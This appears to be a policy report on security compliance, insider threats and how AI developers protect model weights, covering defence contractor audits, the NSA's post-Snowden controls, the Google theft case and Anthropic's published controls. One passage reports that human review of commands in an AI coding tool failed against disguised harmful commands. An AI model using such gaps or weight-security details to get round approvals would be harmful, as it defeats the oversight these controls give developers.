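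More than seven years after the 2019 audit, the Pentagon still relies mainly on self-assessment. Contractors that hold the less sensitive kind of information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Those that hold the more sensitive kind assess themselves against all 110 every three years and confirm annually that they still comply. The government also assesses some contractors itself.

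The Pentagon gave two main reasons for the suspension: the programme was driving small businesses away from defence work, and there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites estimates from the US Small Business Administration that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and $388,600 with self-assessment.

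If those figures describe similar firms, suspending the outside assessment saves contractors about a third of the cost. The rest goes on meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, which contractors are still supposed to do. Without an independent check, however, firms could save more by doing less than they claim.

Contractors' self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, but many contractors were unsure that their scores were accurate, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap in two industry surveys. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell compliance products or services, so they benefit when contractors worry.

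The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits CMMC's assessors, also stands to gain from outside assessment. It told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already failed and that about 2,000 contractors had obtained outside certification since early 2025. More persuasively, it admitted that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It said that security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. For this reason, even honest employees can overrate their security.

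The government can punish contractors that lie. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that the Justice Department still pursues contractors under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money through false statements. But this threat existed before CMMC, and The Cyber AB argues that it did not make self-attestation reliable. The Justice Department also has to find out that a statement is false, which is difficult if nobody inspects the company.

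The Pentagon has not decided what will replace the suspended assessments. It asked for comments on "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of over 1,100 responses supported the pause. She also said the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

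### What companies stand to lose

Overseers rarely use their harshest penalties. Mitch and colleagues found that they usually give a company a chance to correct its failings, often through a plan with deadlines, and reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The threat of a penalty can work even if it is rarely carried out, but only if the company cannot easily leave the regulated business. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a plant, whereas rules imposed by contract apply only to companies that want the contract. The Small Business Administration says many small firms have given up defence work or considered doing so.

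Bad publicity can affect companies that have no government contract to lose. The US health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a website often called the "wall of shame". Laws in American states also require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. These laws make it harder to hide a breach, though they do not specify how a company must protect the data.

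In 2011 Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti published one of the few measurements of the effects of data breach disclosure laws. States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Since breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known identity theft, the reduction in all identity theft would be about 2 percent.

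That is a small effect, though the laws are also fairly cheap. The study could not determine whether companies had improved their security or customers had protected themselves after a warning, for example by watching their bank accounts. A company also cannot report a theft it never notices, so a notification law may discourage companies from looking hard for thefts.

The card networks tried a more direct approach by changing who paid for fraud. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on a card, but not the chip that was replacing it. The banks that issued cards had usually paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops. From October 2015, a shop that could not read chips was generally liable when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. No inspector had to visit the shop, and its owner could compare the price of a new terminal with the likely cost of fraud.

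Visa reported that about 392,000 American shops accepted its chip cards in September 2015 and more than 2.7 million did by December 2017. At shops that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud was 76 percent lower in December 2017 than two years earlier. These are Visa's own figures, and banks were issuing more chip cards at the same time, so the liability rule may not be the only cause. But the result fits Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud in different countries.

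Criminals also moved to remote payments, such as online purchases, where chips did not help. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million despite the chips. Online fraud was already growing, so the chips did not necessarily cause all of the increase in remote fraud.

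Shifting liability works best when someone can count the losses and trace them to a particular company. Banks can do this with fraudulent payments, because customers dispute them. It would be much harder with stolen model weights. Even if the developer noticed the theft, victims of crimes committed with the model might not know which model the criminals had used.

### When did a passed audit mean real protection?

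Critics often object that compliance regimes produce paperwork instead of security. Davies said, "Compliance doesn't equal security." A CMMC assessment describes a contractor's defences at one moment, and Davies complained that the programme concentrated on data and did not cover production-line machinery. A manufacturer could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack that stopped its factory.

Even The Cyber AB agrees that there is too much paperwork. To pass its own assessment, it had to write numerous policies and procedures, some in wording that advisers recommended. It said that most of this documentation did little to reduce risk. It found multi-factor login, restricted access, activity logs and prompt patching much more useful. The standard that led to the paperwork also includes these controls among its 110 requirements.

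Online shops can pass the payment card industry's security checks without being secure. The industry's standard requires many of them to have an approved company scan their systems for weaknesses. In 2020 Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested six scanning services on a shopping website they had deliberately made vulnerable. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and some certified the site while it still had serious known flaws. The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have made them fail.

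A shop chooses and pays its own scanning company, so a strict scanner risks losing customers to a lenient one. Anderson had warned about the same conflict of interest in official security certificates. Outside assessment is therefore not automatically independent. CMMC's assessors would also work for the contractors they inspect. Accreditation can limit the problem if someone checks the assessors' work and removes those who pass insecure companies.

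How specific the rules are also matters. A security manager who worked with the rules for classified information told Mitch and colleagues that detailed instructions are easier to understand and check. But companies may follow them mechanically, even where they don't suit the site. For a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus, requiring secure doors on that building makes more sense than requiring a fence around the campus. Rules that specify only the outcome avoid this problem, but they need up-to-date guidance and inspectors who can judge each plan. A 2020 review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years.

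Inspections have been more informative when inspectors checked directly for the protections. The 2019 defence audit and the health department's audits both revealed missing safeguards that self-assessment had not. Passing such an inspection is reasonable evidence that a company has the protections the inspectors examined, but not good evidence about anything outside the standard or about what the company did after the inspectors left.

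Federal deadlines for software updates come closer to measuring protection directly. In November 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. It published a list of these flaws with a deadline for each, typically two weeks for new ones. To meet a deadline, an agency has to fix the flaw or disconnect the system, and writing a better policy is not enough. Automated tools can check for many flaws continuously, so the overseer does not have to wait three years for the next assessment.

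In 2023 CISA reported that agencies fixed flaws on the list an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. Some of the difference is probably because flaws under attack get more attention anyway. But the security company Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies met the deadlines more often than organisations not bound by them, which suggests that the order helped. The order's main weakness is that a flaw joins the list only after attackers have started using it, so an agency can meet every deadline and still be broken into.

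An overseer could apply the same approach to some protections for model weights. It could count the accounts that can copy the weights, or have a tester try to copy them without a second person's approval. Either check would reveal more than a written access policy, but the overseer would need to repeat it because a manager can later exempt a team from the restrictions.

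## Do organisations keep insider controls in place?

Between 2010 and 2023, the United States had three large leaks of classified documents, each by one person in a fairly junior job. Agencies were still installing the controls ordered after the first leak when the second happened. Insider controls should be more likely to last in intelligence agencies and armed forces than in most companies, because these organisations hold secrets that foreign governments want, they vet their staff, and courts can imprison anyone who leaks.

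### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks. Congress had passed a law in 2007 requiring military and intelligence agencies to put access controls and audit tools on classified systems. According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, the Defense Department began installing these controls and tools on computers in the United States in 2008 but found it harder in Iraq because the equipment there was too varied.

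Before the leak, Manning's direct supervisor advised against sending her to Iraq because she had thrown chairs at colleagues, but superior officers ignored the advice, according to press reports collected by O'Brien in *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6*. Monitoring software did not catch her. An informant turned her in, as Prince (2010) notes in *WikiLeaks Controvesy Highlights Insider Threats*.

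President Obama responded in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). It required every agency with classified networks to put a senior official in charge, set up a programme to detect insider threats, assess its own compliance each year and submit to independent assessments. It also gave a task force one year to write minimum standards. The order covered most of what Mitch and colleagues look for in a compliance regime, but it named no penalty for an agency that fell short.

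The order made the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, jointly responsible for setting technical safeguards and checking whether other agencies used them. The next major leak came from the NSA itself, where Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. As in Iraq, controls came last where they were hard to install. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at Snowden's site because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it.

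In *Insider Threats* (2015), the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the parts of the Defense Department it had examined had "begun implementing" the programmes Obama ordered in 2011. Homeland Security Today called the department's record mixed.

The third leaker was Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who helped run computer networks at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he posted hundreds of pages of classified information on a social media platform, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. The US Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* reports that members of his unit knew he was looking up intelligence and failed to take proper action, but that investigators found no evidence his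 supervisors knew he was leaking it. Investigators also found that people had confused permission to use a classified system with a need to read what was on it, and that nobody supervised the night shift properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander.

The Pentagon then issued new rules for handling classified information. Most of them were steps it should have taken long before, according to Federal News Network's *Is the Defense Department getting serious about insider threats?*

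### What inspectors found at the NSA

An audit of the NSA is better evidence about insider controls than leaks alone, because the auditors examined the controls themselves. Leaks are a poor measure because the public rarely hears when a control prevents one.

After Snowden's disclosures, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced a two-person rule. System administrators would need a second administrator present to access or move important information, and entering a server room would also require two people. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Alexander also thought too many people had access. The NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013), and The Washington Times (2013) reported that he planned to eliminate 90 percent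 of those jobs.

The NSA drew up 40 measures in all and was supposed to finish them by June 2015. That month it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check, and in 2016 inspectors visited four sites and examined seven of the measures that mattered most for insider risk. A redacted version of their report became public only in June 2017, after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

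| Measure | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Define levels of access for administrators | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; some equipment inside was unlocked |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
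| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

In July 2013, the NSA reported that it had finished reducing its number of privileged users, people with more access than ordinary work requires. Officials could not show the inspectors how many there had been before or after the reduction, and they no longer had the spreadsheet containing the original list. They had taken access away from some users and made them reapply, then reported the result as a reduction when it was the first reliable count. The number kept rising after that.

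Similarly, the NSA's old list of people who could copy data onto removable media had become corrupted, so officials compared the number of new applications with an estimate they could not support and declared the work complete. Like the defence contractors, the agency was assessing itself, and in some cases staff wrote the internal report on a measure only after the NSA had said the measure was finished.

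The NSA defended its progress as "a good news story". It said that it had acted urgently while its mission changed daily, and that no plan could remove all risk. The inspectors accepted that it had reduced some risks. Even a partly implemented two-person rule is better than none. The inspectors had also chosen the measures and sites deliberately rather than at random, so their results do not show how well the NSA carried out the other 33 measures. But Congress and the agency's director had asked for this work after the worst leak in its history, and three years later the NSA still could not show that fewer people had powerful access.

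Auditors found comparable gaps at Advana, a newer Pentagon data platform. MeriTalk reports that the office running it had approved 26 of 29 privileged users without accurate and complete request forms, and had no effective process for monitoring access. An AI developer can stay within RAND's limit on how many people may copy its model weights only if someone maintains the list of those people and removes names from it.

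### Why managers misjudge their own people

Sixty years of insider cases from nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units suggest that the NSA's troubles were not unique. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from such cases, mainly for managers of nuclear facilities. Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, so the guide cannot show how often insider controls fail, but the same mistakes recur in otherwise very different organisations.

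Managers trust their own staff too much. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, but organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume that betrayal happens elsewhere, and they have reason to encourage that belief because it is good for morale. After the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar in 1984, officials strengthened her security against attack from outside. Some of them also suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation for treating all religions equally. That October, two of her Sikh guards, one of them a long-standing favourite, killed her.

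Removing every Sikh from Indira Gandhi's bodyguard would have punished many loyal guards for their religion. A rule against any guard being alone with her might have avoided that injustice, but it would not have been enough to protect her, because the two guards who killed her conspired. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite.

The same difficulty is a reason not to rely on any single safeguard. Northern Bank in Belfast had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and forced the men to help them steal £26 million. The two-person rule worked as designed, and nobody proved that the vetting had failed. Prosecutors charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The bank needed another barrier that the managers could not control,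 such as a delay or an alarm.

Organisations fail to act on warning signs because reporting a colleague is unpleasant. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had spent years telling colleagues and superiors that he approved of suicide bombers. Removing him would have meant a long, tedious procedure. He was about to move to another base anyway, psychiatrists were scarce, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching his emails.

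One study found that 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague. This is a weaker argument for watching staff closely than it seems, because the study started with saboteurs and did not count employees who argue with their boss and worry their colleagues but never sabotage anything. Those employees certainly far outnumber the saboteurs.

### Where two-person rules have lasted

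Two-person rules for bank vaults and nuclear weapons have lasted for generations. In American missile silos, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Some areas around nuclear weapons are "no-lone zones", where nobody may be without a qualified companion. The Navy adopted two-person control for the keys to its encryption machines later, after learning in 1985 that a warrant officer, John Walker, had been selling such keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. When the NSA announced its own two-person rule, Schneier recalled the Walker case.

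These rules last partly because of how the work is designed. A launch crew has two members because the procedure needs two, so neither has to interrupt other work to approve a colleague's request. American bank regulators recommend that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year. Someone else does their work during that time, which often exposes fraud that needs daily attention to stay hidden. The absent employee loses nothing by complying, and the bank has to train a substitute anyway.

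Outsiders also check these controls. Federal examiners visit American banks every 12 to 18 months, and insurers that cover theft by employees ask how a bank divides its duties. Military inspectors test nuclear units regularly, and a unit that fails can lose the certification it needs to handle weapons. The people in charge can also be punished personally. Bank regulators can fine individuals and ban them from the industry. In 2007, several people in the Air Force skipped their checks, and a crew flew six nuclear missiles across the United States by mistake. Commanders lost their posts, and the next year the defence secretary forced out the Air Force's two top leaders, partly over its handling of nuclear weapons.

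Inspection helps only if the organisation cannot rig it. Bunn and Sagan describe a case at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, where the company that supplied the guards received $2.2 million in bonuses for excellent performance in mock attacks. Its managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

Banks enforce separation of duties least where it would hinder a profitable employee. At the British bank Barings, Nick Leeson both traded in Singapore and ran the office that recorded his trades. Internal auditors recommended separating the two jobs in 1994, but he appeared to be earning a large share of the bank's profits, and managers did not act in time. In early 1995, his hidden losses of more than £800 million destroyed the bank. Leeson's apparent profits gave him bargaining power that a vault clerk lacks. At an AI developer, the people who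 most need to work with model weights may be closer to Leeson's position.

### Theft at Google and other technology companies

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them, and the software that runs thousands of them as one supercomputer. He did not take model weights. While still at Google he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

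Google took about 19 months to notice the copying. According to the original 2024 indictment, it detected an upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who signed a statement that he had kept nothing. Google did not learn until the end of that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. That gave it a reason to search its logs, where it found the earlier copying. Prosecutors said a colleague had helped Ding appear to be at the office while he was in China.

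A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company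 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped his defence, but it also suggests that Google's controls were weak. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for that long at a company with Google's engineers, a trained agent could probably do better. Ding's sentence was also far shorter than Teixeira's 15 years, so an AI developer cannot rely on the courts to deter its staff as much as a military unit can.

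Other suspected thefts have come to light partly by chance. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded some 14,000 files before leaving Waymo. Waymo said its suspicions grew when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber design that resembled Waymo's. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to taking one file and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

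AI developers now make similar accusations against each other. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI staff to get trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not set out facts showing wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a revised one. Such lawsuits are a poor guide to how much theft there is, because a company may sue partly to discourage a rival from hiring its staff, and it cannot sue over a theft it has not noticed.

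Developers have started to respond with vetting, restricted areas and monitoring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors people seek jobs there under false identities.

### What heavy controls cost

Monitoring can make employees behave worse. In a 2022 study by Chase Thiel and colleagues, monitored workers were more likely to report breaking rules, including by stealing office equipment. In a follow-up experiment, people told they were under surveillance cheated more often than those who were not. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. A 2022 review of 94 samples by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance on average and slightly increased stress. Workers minded less when the employer was open about the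 monitoring and kept it limited.

A study of 392 restaurants by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee provides evidence on the other side. The owners installed software that flagged likely theft by waiters. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because the existing staff changed their behaviour. The software checked records the restaurants already kept for one kind of misconduct, a much narrower form of monitoring than reading employees' messages. An AI developer that logs every attempt to copy model weights is doing something closer to what the restaurants did than one that monitors everything its researchers type.

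Broad screening also flags many innocent people, because spies are rare. In its 2003 report on lie detectors, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a test set to catch eight of the spies. Even on generous assumptions about accuracy, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so 199 out of every 200 people who failed would be innocent. The Council concluded that lie detectors were too inaccurate for screening staff at the national weapons laboratories, and the Energy Department proposed cutting the number of jobs that required a test from about 20,000 to about 4,500.

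Insider programmes may also silence people who have something important to report. Obama's order barred the programmes from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. In practice, agencies sometimes failed to distinguish these disclosures from other leaks. The McClatchy newspapers reported in 2013 that the Pentagon had instructed managers, in a document, to impress on staff that leaking amounted to aiding the country's enemies. A separate directive in 2012 had protected intelligence employees who raised concerns through official channels, but it largely left out contractors such as Snowden until Congress extended the protection in 2018. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet as a result, and it would be very hard to find out.

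The same conflict has arisen at an AI developer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had dismissed him for leaking after he sent its board a memo calling its security inadequate. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Whoever is right, if the same managers investigate leaks and receive complaints about security, employees will wonder whether making a complaint could get them investigated.

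Suspicion based on nationality causes the most obvious injustice. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, over nuclear weapons data he had copied. They never proved that he meant to give it to China, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the campaign in 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

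Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. AI developers could lose many such researchers. In 2022, according to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States.

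It is also bad security, because Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all born in the United States, as was Robert Hanssen, the FBI analyst who spied for Moscow for two decades. Foreign governments do pressure people whose relatives are under their control, and a developer would be naive to ignore this. It could help employees who face such pressure, and make reporting it safe, without treating everyone from one country as a suspect.

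Bunn and Sagan recommend some measures that are inexpensive and don't intrude on anyone, such as dealing with bullying managers, setting up a complaints process that gets results, and dropping security rules that achieve nothing. By one estimate, at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation achieve nothing. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* also argues against relying on technology alone. But technical limits have one advantage over vetting and surveillance, which is that nobody has to decide who is loyal. A cap on the data leaving a server, for example, applies equally to a new recruit and a founder.

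## What security have AI developers put in place so far?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. Two people familiar with the companies' security reviews told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

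A developer at RAND's SL3 should be able to stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and its own employees, but not a skilled team working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, restrict what employees can reach and check their suppliers more closely. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that these measures could slow model development.

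Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the rating is an outside estimate. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) and other news accounts rely on the same two people, so they do not independently confirm the rating.

An outsider rating a company's security can miss controls that the company keeps secret, but can just as easily miss a forgotten copy of the weights or a team with an exemption. The rating is therefore less certain, but there is no reason to think the true level is higher. When inspectors examined defence contractors and the NSA from the inside, they found fewer working controls than those organisations had reported.

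### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of the dangers its models pose, including how it protects their weights. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls. The table sorts them by what they require of the company: ordinary good practice, controls that slow research, and controls that need years of preparation.

| Control | How it works | Group |
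|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | Staff log in with a physical key that works only for the genuine website | Ordinary good practice |
| Approved devices | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems holding weights | Ordinary good practice |
| Approved software | Employees' devices run only programs that the company has approved in advance | Ordinary good practice |
| Storage restrictions | Cloud settings stop anyone saving weights outside the protected area | Ordinary good practice |
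| Network checks | Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even with a valid login | Ordinary good practice |
| Central monitoring | Software collects activity logs and flags unusual patterns | Ordinary good practice |
| Two-party approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | Slows research |
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Slows research |
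| Separated networks | Barriers hinder an intruder from moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Slows research |
| Hourly logins | Holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Slows research |

Six of the ten measures are ordinary good practice, four slow research at least a little, and none needs years of preparation. A few could go in a different group, because the approved-software rule will annoy an engineer who wants to try a new tool, and an hourly login takes only seconds with a hardware key.

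The list leaves out how strong each control is. A company could truthfully claim to limit outgoing data whether a two-terabyte file would take a week to send, at 3.3 megabytes a second, or about 570 years, at RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Anthropic does not publish its limit and says only that the limit makes theft of a "multi-terabyte" file slower and easier to detect.

It is also unclear how widely the controls apply. For public safety reasons, Anthropic blacked out a note on two-party approval in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the same ten controls in the company's next risk report, published in August, but Anthropic had redacted the caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide its weak points from thieves, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from telling whether it has fully adopted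 each control.

Approvals may also become a formality. Anthropic's AI coding tool prompts the company's employees to review certain commands before it runs them. In February Anthropic reported that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because almost every command is harmless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes automatically. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and more obviously sensitive, so colleagues may read them more carefully. But Anthropic has not published how many requests its approvers receive or how many they refuse.

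### The security push of April 2026

Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes put security ahead of research. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

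If those engineers spent ten weeks on the work and their time is worth $200 an hour, it cost about $12 million, not counting the delayed features. Companies rarely give up that much product development when nothing has been stolen. Anthropic had just built Mythos, which it considered capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

The company says it reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so someone now has to allow each kind of connection. It also retired old infrastructure and began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

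These changes also show that the controls on the February list, though in place, could still be tightened considerably. When Anthropic published the list, at least some clusters must still have allowed outgoing traffic by default, and more accounts had standing access than after the push.

Anthropic did not publish how many accounts had access before or after the reduction. The NSA claimed a similar reduction after Snowden's leak but could not support the claim when inspectors asked. Anthropic may have done much better, but outsiders cannot tell without the account counts.

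### Attackers that Anthropic does not plan for

Anthropic calls its current standard ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 aims to stop most criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds. The company defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, and the definition does not mention skill. A thief as disorganised as Linwei Ding at Google would count as sophisticated if his job involved working with the weights.

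RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers employees who already have access. So by its own description, Anthropic does not aim to meet all of SL3. That is close to the rating in the *Financial Times*. Some of Anthropic's controls, such as two-party approval and limits on outgoing data, restrict insiders, but the company does not claim that they would stop an employee who works with the weights from stealing them.

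The August report kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and for states that use novel attacks. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the higher standard. Anthropic's admission about itself is fairly credible, since it does not help the company's reputation with customers. The claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks less serious if everyone shares it.

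The August report also gave three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences. As developers make it harder to misuse their models or copy them through ordinary customer accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The models also became more valuable between the two reports. In February Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August it had the far more capable Mythos models and an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat better still. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that leaving states out of scope is therefore not good enough. The April push may have made a theft harder, but Anthropic still did not claim to protect its best model from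 the attackers with the most resources.

### OpenAI's controls on its systems

OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its model weights, and that its research systems could connect only to a list of permitted internet addresses. Both controls slow research. The second blocks most outgoing connections, which Anthropic reported making the default on its clusters more than two years later, in August 2026. But company announcements are a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company may introduce a control long before describing it.

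OpenAI reportedly tightened its security in 2025. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was keeping some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, checking fingerprints at the entrances to certain rooms and increasing security at its data centres. It had also limited which employees could know about sensitive algorithms and new products. While it was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been told about it.

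OpenAI had already begun these security changes but sped them up after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only access to those answers, so better protection for weights does not prevent it. The episode still seems to have prompted OpenAI to improve its security generally, including against kinds of theft that DeepSeek had not been accused of.

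### Restricted offices and former intelligence officers

By November 2026 OpenAI had closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and hired from the CIA, according to the *Financial Times* article that Constantin summarises. It has separate meeting rooms for visitors and for private discussions, with different entry rules for each. A bug in one of its meeting rooms was among the cases that drew attention to spying on technology companies. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board.

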